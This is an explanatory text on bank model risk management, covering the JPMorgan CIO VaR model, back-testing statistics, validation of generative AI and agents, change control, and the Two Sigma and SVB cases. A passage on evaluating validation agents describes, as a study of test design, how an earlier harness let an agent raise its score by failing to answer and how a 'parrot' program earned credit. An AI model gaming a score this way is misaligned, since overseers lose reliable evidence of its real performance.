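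The new model's main effect was to let the CIO keep buying while staying comfortably below its risk limit. Under the old model, the CIO would have had to reduce its positions or keep asking senior executives for a higher limit, and each request would have drawn attention to the portfolio. The Senate investigators concluded that the new model's lower risk figure had made more risky trading possible.

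An accurate VaR might not have stopped the traders. Investigators found that the CIO breached its risk limits more than 330 times, across several measures, in the first four months of 2012. Managers mostly disregarded the breaches or raised the limits, and they might well have done the same if an accurate VaR had shown a breach. The model probably made the $6 billion loss larger, but no one can say by how much.

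### Why an independent review failed

The Model Review Group was formally independent of the traders, and it spotted the manual spreadsheets before it approved the model. But the task force found some evidence that the group had sped up its review under pressure from the CIO and had perhaps become more willing to overlook the operational flaws. Separate reporting lines had not given the group enough reason or backing to make the CIO wait.

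It also lacked knowledge of how the CIO had put the model into operation. The bank's review policy assumed that every business had systems and risk controls like those in the client-facing divisions, but the CIO did not. The reviewers could assess the model's mathematics, but the policy did not require anyone to test its implementation.

The reviewers lost their influence once they approved the model. The CIO then had the lower VaR figure it wanted and little reason to spend money on the automation they had asked for. The reviewers could have made automation a condition of first use. If that was too slow, they could have let the CIO calculate VaR with both models and kept the limit tied to the old one until the automation was complete. Either choice would have left the CIO over its limit for longer, which is presumably why the reviewers would have needed senior management's support.

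Nobody else made up for the weak review. The CIO's own risk managers should have been the next check, but they saw themselves as consumers of the model and left its operation to its developer. According to the trade magazine *CFO*, the task force found that some of them did not feel independent enough to challenge the office's practices. It also found that the office's risk committee seldom met and that its new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders were building the position. JPMorgan Chase had already acknowledged in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) that its scrutiny had not kept pace with the portfolio.

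### The remedies

JPMorgan replaced the CIO managers responsible for the losses and, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), took back as much pay as it could from the people most directly involved. The board cut Dimon's pay for 2012 to $11.5 million, half what he had received the year before.

A board committee recommended several changes that bear on effective challenge, and the full board approved them. The board's risk committee was to get more systematic reports on model approvals and significant model risk, and to tell management what capabilities, standing and independence it expected of risk staff. The bank would need the risk committee's agreement to hire or fire the chief risk officer, and would consult it on that officer's pay. Internal audit was to add people with risk expertise and audit the risk function more systematically. These measures mainly strengthened the standing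 of the people who might say no. The filing also mentions improvements in model governance, but gives no procedure for checking that a business unit has met the conditions of an approval.

On 14 January 2013 JPMorgan agreed to consent orders, which are binding agreements, with the Federal Reserve and the OCC. The OCC, whose own supervision the Senate subcommittee criticized, listed inadequate model development and implementation among the bank's deficiencies. JPMorgan said that many of the actions in the orders matched those its own reviews had recommended. It also kept changing the model. According to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*, a news report from April 2013, the bank had used at least four VaR models for the portfolio since January 2012. The bank said it made the latest switch for consistency with similar products elsewhere in the bank.

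## The tests validators run

JPMorgan's reviewers studied the method behind the CIO's new VaR model but asked for little comparison of its forecasts with actual results. Under the 2011 guidance, that comparison was one of three parts of a full validation. Validators assessed the model's design and data (conceptual soundness), checked that it kept working in daily use (ongoing monitoring), and compared its outputs with what later happened (outcomes analysis). The OCC kept the same three parts in its 2021 handbook. Each part catches different errors. Validators who only review the theory won't find out that someone entered a sum instead of an average, and a back-test run in good years can't show how a model will behave in a recession.

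### Conceptual soundness

Validators started with the developer's documents, which had to justify the model's theory, assumptions, data and calculations. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted validators to compare these choices with published research and alternative approaches, and to run more tests where the developer had provided too little evidence.

Suppose the developer of the earlier hypothetical mortgage model, which covers $40 billion of loans, fitted it to loans made between 2012 and 2019, when US house prices were rising. Few of those borrowers ever owed more than their home was worth, so the data contain little evidence about how such borrowers behave. The developer may have set aside a fifth of the loans and shown that the model predicts them well, but those loans come from the same years. The agencies regarded such holdout tests as a normal part of development, not as a substitute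 for back-testing.

In a sensitivity analysis, the validator changes an input slightly and checks whether the output moves by a reasonable amount. If a rise in unemployment from 5.0% to 5.1% doubles the forecast loss, the model is probably unstable. The agencies also suggested changing several inputs together, because they can interact. Suppose the model forecasts that 2% of the $40 billion mortgage balance will default and that the bank will lose 20% of the defaulted balance. The expected loss is 2% × 20% × $40 billion, or $160 million. Doubling either percentage alone raises it to $320 million. But a fall in house prices would raise both percentages, and if both doubled, the expected loss would be $640 million. A validator who tested the inputs one at a time and added up the increases would expect only $480 million.

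Stress tests use extreme values to find where a model stops working. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, a 2026 paper, contrasts them with ordinary validation, which focuses on average accuracy under familiar conditions. If the mortgage model predicts fewer defaults when house prices fall by 40% than when they fall by 30%, it is flawed, even though the data include no 40% fall. The bank might then rebuild the model or forbid its use for falls of more than 30%. The agencies expected management to decide beforehand how it would use such results.

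### Ongoing monitoring

Monitoring began when the bank first used the model for real business. One part of it, process verification, checked that the data feeds, code and reports still worked as designed. For example, a credit bureau might start recording a missing payment history as zero late payments. The scorecard's code would be unchanged, but applicants with no history would now receive the 60 points for a clean record. The agencies said that spreadsheets and other tools that users had built were especially prone to such errors.

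Benchmarking compares a model's inputs or outputs with those of another model or data source. A bank can compare its scorecard with one from a vendor, or check a fast pricing model against a more accurate one that takes too long to run every day. A difference does not show which model is wrong. Agreement can also mislead, because two models that use the same house-price forecast may share its error. The agencies wanted banks to investigate differences and warned them not to be too reassured by a match.

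Validators also looked at overrides, cases where staff ignored or changed the model's output. Suppose loan officers approve 500 applicants who scored below the cut-off, and 4% of them default, compared with 6% of applicants just above it. The officers seem to know something that the scorecard leaves out, such as a confirmed job offer. If 15% default instead, the bank should probably stop the overrides and keep the scorecard as it is. Under the guidance, a high rate of overrides, or a record of overrides that improved results, was often a sign that the model needed rebuilding.

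### Back-testing a VaR model

Outcomes analysis depends on what the bank needs from the model. A scorecard that only ranks applicants can be useful even if its predicted default rates are too low, but a model used to set loss reserves can't be useful with the same error. Value at risk (VaR) is the best-known case for back-testing because a trading desk produces a new result every day.

The bank in the earlier example has a VaR of $50 million at the 1% level, also known as a 99% VaR. A day with a larger loss is an exception. Over 250 trading days, about a year, a correct model should have 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions on average.

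The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, sets international standards for judging the count in its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. Zero to four exceptions fall in a green zone, five to nine in an amber zone and ten or more in a red zone. According to the committee, a green result does not in itself suggest a problem, an amber one raises doubts without settling them, and a red one almost certainly means that the model is faulty. The count also affects capital. Before any other additions, a bank multiplies its model-based requirement by 1.50 in the green zone, 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone and 2.00 in the red zone. US rules have used the same mechanism. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), banks counted their exceptions every quarter over the previous 250 business days and looked up the multiplier for that count.

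If exceptions on different days are independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance that a correct model has exactly k of them:

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The chances of zero, one, two, three and four exceptions are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. They add up to 89.2%, so a correct model has five or more exceptions in about 11% of years.

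Suppose the model is wrong and its VaR covers only 98% of days. Replacing 0.01 with 0.02 and 0.99 with 0.98 in the formula gives a 44% chance of four exceptions or fewer, which would put the model in the green zone even though it averages twice as many exceptions as it should.

Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other, as the committee's figures show.

| Reject the model at | Chance of rejecting a correct model | Chance of accepting a model with 98% coverage | Chance of accepting a model with 97% coverage |
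|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more exceptions | 45.7% | 12.2% | 1.9% |
| 5 or more | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| 10 or more | under 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

The committee rejected a single pass mark for this reason. When a model falls in the amber zone, the committee wants supervisors, before acting, to encourage the bank to present more information about the model.

### The Kupiec test

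Paul Kupiec's 1995 test, one of the standard methods listed in the online textbook *Backtesting and Limits*, condenses the comparison into one number, a likelihood ratio:

LR = −2 × ln { [(1 − p)^(T − x) × p^x] / [(1 − x/T)^(T − x) × (x/T)^x] }

T is the number of days, x is the number of exceptions, and p is the exception rate the model predicts, here 0.01. The top of the fraction is the likelihood of the observed result if the model is correct, and the bottom is its likelihood if the true rate is the observed rate, x/T, which fits the data best. A large LR means the predicted rate fits much worse than the observed one. If the model is correct and the sample is long enough, LR exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time, so validators who accept a 5% risk of a false alarm reject the model when LR is above that value.

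With seven exceptions in 250 days, the observed rate is 2.8%, and the formula simplifies to:

LR = 2 × [7 × ln(0.028 / 0.01) + 243 × ln(0.972 / 0.99)] = 2 × (7.21 − 4.46) = 5.5

This is above 3.84, so the test rejects the model. With six exceptions, the LR is about 3.6 and the model passes. With zero, it is about 5.0 and the model fails for being too cautious. A correct model has zero exceptions in 8.1% of years and seven or more in 1.4%, so the test wrongly rejects it about 9.5% of the time, almost double the nominal 5%. The rates differ because the 3.84 threshold is only approximate when exceptions are this rare.

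The test also often misses moderate errors. A model with 98% coverage passes in about three-quarters of years, because it has between one and six exceptions. With 1,000 days of data it would pass only about 22% of the time, but collecting that much data takes four years, and by then the bank's portfolio and the market may have changed.

Large errors show up much faster. If trading results follow a normal distribution and a 99% VaR model reports half the true figure, losses will exceed the reported figure on about 12% of days. That is two or three exceptions in the first month, about as many as a correct model has in a year. If the CIO's new model really did report half the true risk, regular back-testing would probably have raised doubts within weeks. But the back-testing would have needed honest daily results, and the CIO's traders were recording favorable values for their positions.

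A bank's actual daily result can mislead a back-test even when it is reported honestly. Fees from new business can offset a trading loss and hide an exception, while trades made during the day can cause a loss on positions the model did not include. The Basel Committee therefore requires two back-tests, one using the actual result and one using the result the bank would have had if it had kept its end-of-day positions unchanged through the next day. The higher of the two exception counts determines the bank's zone.

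Counting exceptions also ignores their size and timing. A loss of $51 million and a loss of $500 million each count once against a VaR of $50 million. Seven exceptions in two weeks produce the same LR as seven spread over the year, although the cluster suggests the model reacts too slowly when markets become volatile. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted banks to check for clusters and test other percentiles.

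### When outcomes arrive late or never

VaR back-tests have these weaknesses even though they produce a new result every day. A mortgage model may forecast losses over many years, and a bank would need 250 years to collect 250 annual results. Having thousands of loans adds less evidence than it seems to, because one recession can affect them all at once.

For models with long horizons, the agencies wanted banks to use early-warning measures soon after launch. A validator might look at the share of new borrowers who are 30 days late after three months. If the model's forecast implies 1% and the actual figure is 2%, the bank has reason to investigate long before most defaults occur. Early lateness is an imperfect proxy for default, since some late borrowers catch up and some punctual ones later default. The agencies still expected a proper back-test once the data existed.

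A bank doesn't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so a scorecard that wrongly rejects good customers can look excellent on the accounts the bank did open. One remedy is to approve a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off. With 200 accounts and a $500 limit on each, the bank would risk at most $100,000 of principal to learn how often such applicants repay, which it can't learn from its existing customers.

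A price for a derivative that hardly trades is even harder to check. Validators can build a challenger model, a second model for the same task that uses a different method or different data, and investigate where the two disagree. This tests how much the price depends on the developer's choices, but both models could be wrong. The agencies told banks with too little data for back-testing or sensitivity analysis to pay more attention to the model's limitations and to inform senior management about them. The bank might, for example, cap the value of contracts it prices with the model.

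Vendor models are also hard to validate because the vendor may keep the code secret. The guidance called for vendors to explain the design and supply test results, but the bank still had to validate its own use of the product. Without the code, validators had to rely more on changing the inputs, comparing the outputs with a benchmark and tracking results for the bank's own customers. Most banks that use large language models have the same problem because another company trained the model.

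### Machine-learned and generative models

A machine-learned default model still produces a number that the bank can compare with later defaults, so validators can back-test it and benchmark it against an ordinary scorecard. Conceptual soundness is harder to assess because no one chose the model's thousands of internal rules individually, and there may be no theory behind them to review. Validators can use methods such as SHAP and LIME to estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction, then judge whether the important inputs make sense.

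The old tests suit generative models, which produce text or other content, less well. In *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025) adapted each part of a validation to such models. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo but wrote in their own names, a year before the agencies left generative AI out of the 2026 guidance. They proposed methods but reported no results from a real validation, so the paper is better evidence of how bank validators think than of how well the methods work.

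Several familiar validation tests also apply to language models. A validator can benchmark a model that writes summaries against a simpler one that copies key sentences from the source, to judge whether the extra complexity is worth it. To test robustness, the validator replaces words in the input with synonyms or adds spelling mistakes, then checks that the meaning of the output stays the same. Software can also sort inputs into groups of similar texts to find the groups on which the model does badly. Validators should also compare answers from the test system and the live one, since the same prompt can produce different answers in each.

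Validators mostly can't check a large language model's training data the way they check a conventional model's. Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider it virtually impossible for a bank to test the integrity of the vast public datasets behind these models, so the bank has to look for bias in the outputs instead. The explanation methods SHAP and LIME become computationally demanding and explain only the effect of individual words or word fragments. A validator may be able to trace a fact in one summary to its source, but explaining the model's behavior in general requires research that nobody has yet done.

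Replication is difficult as well, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. The validator can record the random-number settings and try to reproduce the output exactly. If that fails, the validator can run the same prompt many times and measure how much the meaning varies.

Validators often have no single correct output to compare with. Two summaries of a customer's complaint can both be good, and a fluent one may get the disputed amount wrong. Human reviewers can score each summary for completeness and accuracy, but this is too expensive at scale. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe several automatic checks for hallucinations (plausible but false statements). One uses a separate model to look for contradictions between the summary and its source. Another generates several answers to the same prompt and treats inconsistency as a warning, but it misses errors that the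 model repeats every time. A third uses a language model to turn the summary's main claims into questions, answer them separately and compare the answers with the summary.

These checks make mistakes too, so people have to review a sample of the results. Suppose an automatic judge flags 80 of 1,000 summaries as wrong. Reviewers read all 80 and find that 56 are wrong. They also read 100 of the 920 that the judge passed and find errors in five, which suggests about 46 errors among the 920. The best estimate of the error rate is (56 + 46) / 1,000, or 10.2%, instead of the judge's 8%. The 46 is extrapolated from only five errors, so the true rate could be a good deal higher or lower.

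### Limits on use and the problem of agents

Since the tests leave so much uncertainty, Bhattacharyya and colleagues rely heavily on controls over use. A bank can lock a model to one approved task, restrict who may use it, block certain prompts, screen the outputs with other models and keep records of conversations. It can also require an expert to review every output before anyone acts on it. Expert review may be a weaker control than it sounds. Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, considered overall accountability more important.

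Limiting a model to one task also removes much of the appeal of a general-purpose system. In April 2026, Xiao's *The do-it-all machine* described banks as racing to understand the risks of such multi-purpose bots. The difficulty is greater with agents, AI systems that take a series of actions with tools such as databases and payment software. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that an agent may respond to identical prompts with different actions, and its behavior depends on the documents it retrieves, the tools it can call and the other agents it works with. A validator who tests only the underlying language model therefore misses much of what determines the result. The paper describes traditional validation as a check at one point in time. That is a little unfair to the 2011 guidance, which called for continued monitoring, though of a model's estimates and not of actions such as executing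 a trade.

In a framework for its examiners, the OCC (2026) suggests that agents whose failure would do more harm may need more independent validation. Its example is a simple rule-based agent that can start payments, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. General management standards don't replace tests of the particular agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that a certificate for a bank's AI management system doesn't cover how any one agent behaves.

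### Experiments with automated validation

Language models might also do some of the validators' work. Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan (2025), in *Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services*, built one team of agents to develop models and another to validate them. The three researchers worked at the credit card company Discover Financial Services but used only public data. In the validation team, one agent compared the developers' documentation with a modeling guide, another retrained the model to check whether the results were the same, a third examined the model's assumptions and most important inputs, and a fourth altered the test data. A judge agent reviewed their work, and a human expert assigned the tasks and corrected errors.

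The altered data exposed weaknesses that the original tests had missed. When the agent randomly shifted the inputs in a set of 284,807 card transactions, the fraud model's accuracy barely changed, from 99.9% to 99.8%, but its precision, the share of its fraud alarms that were correct, fell from 97.6% to 54.1%. Accuracy was a poor measure here because a model that never raised an alarm would have scored 99.83%, the share of transactions that were legitimate. On a set of 32,581 loans, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 79.1% and precision from 97.2% to 52.2%. These results show that the models are fragile, but not how they would perform in a realistic crisis, because random shifts don't resemble a recession or a new type of fraud.

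A third model, for credit card approvals, scored about 99.9% and hardly got worse on the altered data. Okpala and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had captured the patterns well. An experienced validator would probably have been suspicious of a score so close to perfect and checked whether information about the outcome had leaked into the inputs.

The researchers checked the agents' code and results themselves and found them consistent and accurate. They estimated a 1% to 10% chance that an output would not match expectations, which was one of their reasons for keeping a person in charge. They did not plant errors for the agents to find or compare the agents with human validators. The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, which are far behind the best models of late 2026, so their results are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

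Another objection, from Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026) in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, is that Okpala and colleagues did not compare their validation agents with ordinary scripts that run a fixed list of tests. If a bank organizes its data, writes such scripts and adds an agent all at once, it may credit the agent with improvements that came from the scripts.

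Ahmadi Achachlouei created six versions of an artificial credit scorecard and planted five faults among them. Scripts reported three of the faults, including a wrong weight that raised an applicant's score from 536 to 561, past the cut-off of 550. They missed the other two. One of these was a note in which the developer called the default forecasts acceptable, although one group of customers had 45 defaults against an expected 20.

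The experiment then scored five simple programs that stood in for agents. One, the "parrot", only repeated what the scripts had already reported. It still got credit for three of the five faults and handled four of the six versions correctly. Three other flawed programs got the same scores. One asked for more evidence about everything, one reported harmless differences as defects, and one accepted whatever the developer had written. Only the fifth, which had the right answers built in, found the two faults the scripts had missed.

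Under Ahmadi Achachlouei's scoring rules, an agent gets credit for detection only if it finds something the scripts did not, and loses marks for false alarms and unnecessary requests. The four flawed programs all score zero out of two for detection, and their other marks show what is wrong with each. When the researcher added a script that checked defaults in each customer group, the parrot's total under the ordinary scoring rose to four out of five, although the parrot hadn't changed.

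An earlier version of the test software passed all 62 of its checks even though it left missing or invalid answers out of the error rate, so an agent could have improved its score by failing to answer.

No real agent has yet gone through this test. Ahmadi Achachlouei plans a pilot with 12 independent sets of cases and two human validators who won't know which outputs came from the agent. The pilot can show whether such a trial is practical, but it is too small to show that an agent is safe. If an agent made no serious mistake in 12 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence, since 1 − 0.05^(1/12) = 0.22. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 trials without a failure.

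## Controlling changes to code, parameters and assumptions

A validator's tests apply only to the version of the model tested. If someone later edits the code or replaces a single stored number, the bank is using a model nobody has checked, even though its inventory still lists the model as validated. To prevent this, banks needed change control, a set of rules on who could alter a model and how.

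### What the 2011 guidance required

The central rule, set out in one sentence of the Federal Reserve and OCC's 2011 guidance, was that banks should have procedures to ensure that a model's code was correct, that it "cannot be altered except by approved parties", and that auditors could examine a log of every change. The 2026 guidance has no equivalent sentence.

Validators had to examine every redevelopment of a model, and any material change to its structure or technique, before the bank used the new version. Recalibration, which re-estimates a model's parameters without changing its structure, also needed an independent review. Internal auditors checked that the bank had clear written procedures for updating models and tested whether staff followed them.

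The agencies did not say how large a change had to be to count as material. The rule on access also mentioned only computer code, not parameters, the stored numbers that the code uses. A careful reader could have inferred that parameters needed the same protection, because the agencies wanted someone to review recalibrations and warned that ad hoc databases were especially prone to error. But a firm could also lock its code, let anyone change the parameters, and believe it had complied.

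### One change from request to live use

Suppose the developer of the credit card scorecard wants to raise the points for renters from 15 to 20 and leave the cut-off at 95. The edit changes one number, but a bank with good change control would handle it in seven steps.

The developer first files a request that states the change, the reason and the expected effect. The developer wants this change because renters repay better than their scores imply. Among accounts the bank opened two years ago with scores from 95 to 99, 3% of renters have defaulted, compared with 5% of homeowners.

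The bank then checks whether the change is material. Under its policy, a change is material if it alters the structure of a model or reverses more than 1% of its decisions. This change would reverse 2%, because 400 of the 20,000 people who apply each month are renters with scores from 90 to 94, who would now pass. It is therefore material. With an average credit line of $5,000, it would also add $2 million of new credit lines a month. A test based on the amount of code changed would have ranked this edit among the bank's most trivial.

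A developer who wanted to avoid review could raise the points by one each month for five months. Each step would reverse about 80 decisions, or 0.4%, and pass as immaterial. The bank can prevent this by comparing every new version with the last one a validator examined, instead of with last month's. The third step would then bring the total to about 1.2% and trigger a review. Control staff should also check some of the changes that developers labeled immaterial, since the label saves the developer work.

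The third step is independent review, in which the validator repeats the developer's comparison on accounts from a different year and asks whether something else could explain the gap, such as a promotion for renters in a few prosperous cities. The accounts also contain little direct evidence about the renters the change would let in, because the bank rejected nearly all applicants with such scores.

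Then the bank runs both versions in parallel for a month. Each scores the same 20,000 applications, but the bank uses only the old version's scores to decide who gets a card. Under the new version, 400 rejections should become approvals, no approvals should become rejections, and scores should stay the same for everyone who doesn't rent. If a few homeowners' scores change, the edit has affected something it shouldn't have. JPMorgan's reviewers skipped this comparison when they approved the new VaR model in 2012.

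Within weeks, a parallel run shows what a change does, but not whether the new version is better. To find that out, the agencies wanted the bank to also test both versions against actual outcomes. If the new version did no better than the old one, the bank probably had to change it further or redesign it before switching. The bank in the example can rescore its two-year-old accounts with both versions. The renters who scored 95 to 99 would move up to 100 to 104. If homeowners in that range defaulted at about 3%, as those renters did, the new points are an improvement.

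At the fifth step, the validator approves the change. The approval must identify one exact version, because a developer may keep making small corrections during the review. Software can identify the version with a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single character in the file will almost certainly change the hash. The approval record contains the hash, the test results, the names of the people involved and instructions for restoring the old version.

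Someone other than the developer then installs the new version. This person only has to confirm that the file's hash matches the one in the approval, and doesn't need to understand credit scoring. The developer has no permission to write to the live system, and would need an accomplice or a stolen password to install anything else.

The last step repeats every night for as long as the bank uses the model. A program calculates the hashes of the live files, compares them with the approved ones, and alerts control staff to any difference. The check covers only the files on its list, so if the scorecard's code reads the renters' points from a separate table that isn't listed, somebody can change the table and every hash will still match. A second program can catch this by feeding the live model the same 1,000 old applications each night and checking that the scores haven't changed.

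A bank can't always complete all seven steps before changing a model. If a credit bureau changes its data format, the scorecard may start producing meaningless scores, and somebody has to repair it that day. A reasonable emergency rule lets a named person make the repair while a second person watches, and requires a validator to review it within a few days. Control staff should count these repairs, because a team that has an emergency every week is probably using the rule to avoid the normal review.

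### How Two Sigma's parameters escaped its controls

Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund manager, trades on forecasts from computer models. It is not a bank, so SR 11-7 did not bind it, but it had formal procedures for approving its models and still lost control of them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment advisers, settled charges against two of the firm's companies on 16 January 2025, and the companies neither admitted nor denied its findings (SEC, 2025). The account below comes from the SEC's order, and no court has tested it at trial.

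Two Sigma had a full approval process for its models and a lighter one for lesser changes. It kept the code of approved models in a locked file. The parameters of its machine-learning models had become too large for that file, so the firm stored them in a database that many employees could edit.

The move made the approval routes much less useful. However thoroughly a committee examined a model, a modeler could later change its forecasts without touching the approved code. Two Sigma moved the parameters for a technical reason, and apparently nobody meant to weaken the control, which had depended on where they were stored. A bank would make the same mistake if it locked the scorecard's program but kept the points in a shared spreadsheet.

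Employees at Two Sigma had recognized the weakness by March 2019. In May 2022 somebody accidentally overwrote parameters in the database, which showed that the danger was real even if everyone at the firm was honest. The firm also had a ticket system, in which staff file short electronic requests before making changes, but nobody reviewed the tickets. The SEC found that the firm did not address the vulnerabilities until August 2023, more than four years after the first warnings.

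By then one modeler had made unauthorized changes to 14 live models. The changes led Two Sigma to make investments it would not otherwise have made. Some clients gained more than $400 million, and others lost about $165 million.

Clients as a group therefore made a net gain of at least $235 million, which may help to explain why the changes lasted so long. A manager who looked only at total profit would have had no reason to investigate. But the gains did not help the clients who lost money, and the clients who gained had been exposed to risks that nobody had approved.

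Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts during the investigation, and the two companies each agreed to pay a $45 million penalty. "Doing nothing for years is not the answer," said Sanjay Wadhwa, then the acting head of the SEC's enforcement division. The SEC faulted the firm for lacking written policies to deal with the known weaknesses and for failing to supervise the modeler. It therefore treated the missing controls as a breach of the firm's own duty to its clients, not just as a gap that an employee exploited.

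The $90 million also covered a separate violation. Two Sigma had required departing employees to state in their separation agreements that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. The SEC did not link these agreements to the model changes. Still, colleagues are often the first to notice that someone is secretly altering models, and a firm that discourages them from reporting it is less likely to find out.

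### The charges against Jian Wu

On 11 September 2025 the SEC sued Jian Wu, the former Two Sigma modeler whom its January announcement had not named. *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (SEC, 2025) alleges that he manipulated the firm's models to increase his pay. The complaint covers at least 14 models that he created or helped to create, and the period from November 2021 to August 2023, according to FX News Group's *SEC charges quantitative model developer with defrauding Two Sigma*.

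Federal prosecutors announced criminal charges against Wu the same day: one count each of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* that Wu secretly changed his models' parameters after the firm had approved and released them. The prosecutors say the firm paid him about $23 million in inflated year-end compensation as a result, and that he spent part of it on a Manhattan apartment.

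The alleged motive depends on how such firms value a model. Investment Executive's *Quant developer allegedly duped firm* reports that the developer is accused of creating a false impression of "unique alpha". Alpha is return beyond what the market provides, and it is unique if the firm's other models don't already produce it. A firm with hundreds of models gains little from another that makes the same forecasts, so a modeler whose work seems to add something new can expect much higher pay than one who has duplicated a colleague's.

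The prosecutors also allege that Wu tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after approval. A nightly comparison of live models with approved ones would not catch this, because the problem would already be in the approved version. Reviewers would have to choose the test data and run the tests themselves. The prosecutors say that after the firm discovered the scheme, Wu made more unauthorized changes to hide the earlier ones. If a modeler can edit both the parameters and the record of past parameters, investigators may be unable to reconstruct what happened.

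Wu gave a different account in a December 2023 court filing, cited in ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). He blamed the firm's weak controls and said that changing models without approval was common practice there. The SEC's later findings about the firm agree with his claim about weak controls. If unapproved changes were common, it would be harder to show that he knew he was breaking a rule, but that would not explain changes made to cover up other changes.

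None of the allegations against Wu has been proven. He was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, and there appears to be no public report of an arrest or trial since. In its civil case, the SEC is asking the court to make him give up his gains and pay a penalty, and to bar him from the industry.

### Accidents and deliberate changes

The accidental overwrite and the modeler's unauthorized changes went through the same open database, but the same controls would not have stopped both. People who make a mistake generally want it caught, so they follow the procedure, run the tests and explain what they did. Someone who changes a model deliberately for gain knows what the tests check and can keep each change below the threshold for review. The table compares how well common controls work in the two cases.

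| Control | Against an accidental overwrite | Against a hidden change by a modeler |
|---|---|---|
| A ticket before each change | Little use, since nobody plans an accident | Little use, since the modeler can leave the change out |
| No write access to live parameters | Prevents it | Prevents it unless the modeler has an accomplice or another person's password |
| Standard tests before installation | Catch many errors | Catch less, because the modeler can design the change to pass |
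| Nightly match of live models against approvals | Detects it within a day | Detects it within a day if the modeler cannot edit the approved copy or the matching program |
| Backup copies of old versions | Restore the model | Restore it, and show investigators what changed |

Tickets are useful only when someone compares them with the changes that were made. A live change without an approved ticket must be an accident, an unrecorded emergency or a deliberate evasion, and each warrants a follow-up call. The comparison also makes logs manageable. A firm that updates each of its 300 models once a week adds 300 log entries a week, and soon nobody will read them. If a program matches 297 of those entries to approvals, a person has only three to investigate.

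Taking away modelers' write access prevents more harm than any later check, but they have some reason to object, because their research requires changing parameters all day. The usual solution is to keep two copies of the model. Modelers can change the research copy freely, but only the person who installs new versions can update the live copy, and only with approved versions. Keeping two copies takes extra storage and causes some delay, but it would probably have stopped the May 2022 overwrite, and it would have made secret changes to live models much harder.

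Prevention also fails sometimes, because administrators need broad access, passwords leak, and someone may move the parameters again without telling the people who control access. Detecting changes after they are made limits how long the damage lasts. The changes that the SEC attributes to Wu continued for about 21 months. A daily comparison could have exposed the first of them within a day if the alert went to someone outside the modeling team with the authority to switch the model off.

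Machine-learning models make the comparison harder because their parameters are supposed to change. A firm may retrain a model every week on new data, and no reviewer can judge a million new numbers by looking at them. The reviewer can instead approve the training procedure, including the code, the data source, the settings and a limit on how far the forecasts may move in one update. An independent employee can then rerun the procedure from time to time and compare the resulting model's forecasts with the live model's. If they differ by more than the small random variation that training normally produces, the live parameters probably did not come from the approved procedure. Each rerun takes as much computing as the original training, so a firm with large models might rerun only a random sample of updates, without telling the modelers which ones.

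### Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumption

In April 2022 Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) changed a risk model in a way that required no secrecy. SVB served technology and life-science companies, and it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as its customers deposited money they had raised from investors. It put much of this money into long-term mortgage securities. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, about 94% of its deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, so most of its customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly if they came to doubt the bank.

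SVB measured its interest-rate risk partly by the economic value of equity (EVE), which is the estimated current value of a bank's assets minus that of its deposits and other debts. A bank calculates EVE at current interest rates, then again at higher or lower ones. The result depends on duration, which is roughly the percentage by which the value of an asset or debt falls when rates rise by one percentage point. At the end of 2022, the securities SVB intended to hold to maturity had an average duration of 6.2 years, which implies that a one-point rise in rates would reduce their value by about 6.2%.

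Deposits have a duration too, but the bank has to estimate it. Customers can usually withdraw their money whenever they like, yet many leave it for years at little or no interest. Such deposits are a cheap long-term loan that becomes more valuable to the bank as market rates rise. If the bank assumes its customers will stay longer, its deposits appear to offset more of the losses on its securities.

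Changing the assumed duration of deposits can remove a limit breach even when the bank's assets and deposits stay the same. Suppose a bank has assets worth $200 billion with a duration of 4 and deposits worth $180 billion with an assumed duration of 2, so its economic value of equity (EVE) is $20 billion. If rates rise by one percentage point, the assets lose 4%, or $8 billion, and the value of the deposits falls by 2%, or $3.6 billion. EVE drops by $4.4 billion, or 22%, which breaches the bank's limit of 15%. If an analyst changes the assumed duration of the deposits from 2 to 3, their value falls by $5.4 billion instead, and EVE drops by only $2.6 billion, or 13%, which is within the limit.

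SVB did much the same thing in April 2022, when it responded to a breach of its limits on long-term interest-rate risk by lengthening the assumed duration of its deposits. It had breached those limits on and off since 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the bank's failure. The reported risk fell, but as the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* put it, "no risk had been taken off the balance sheet".

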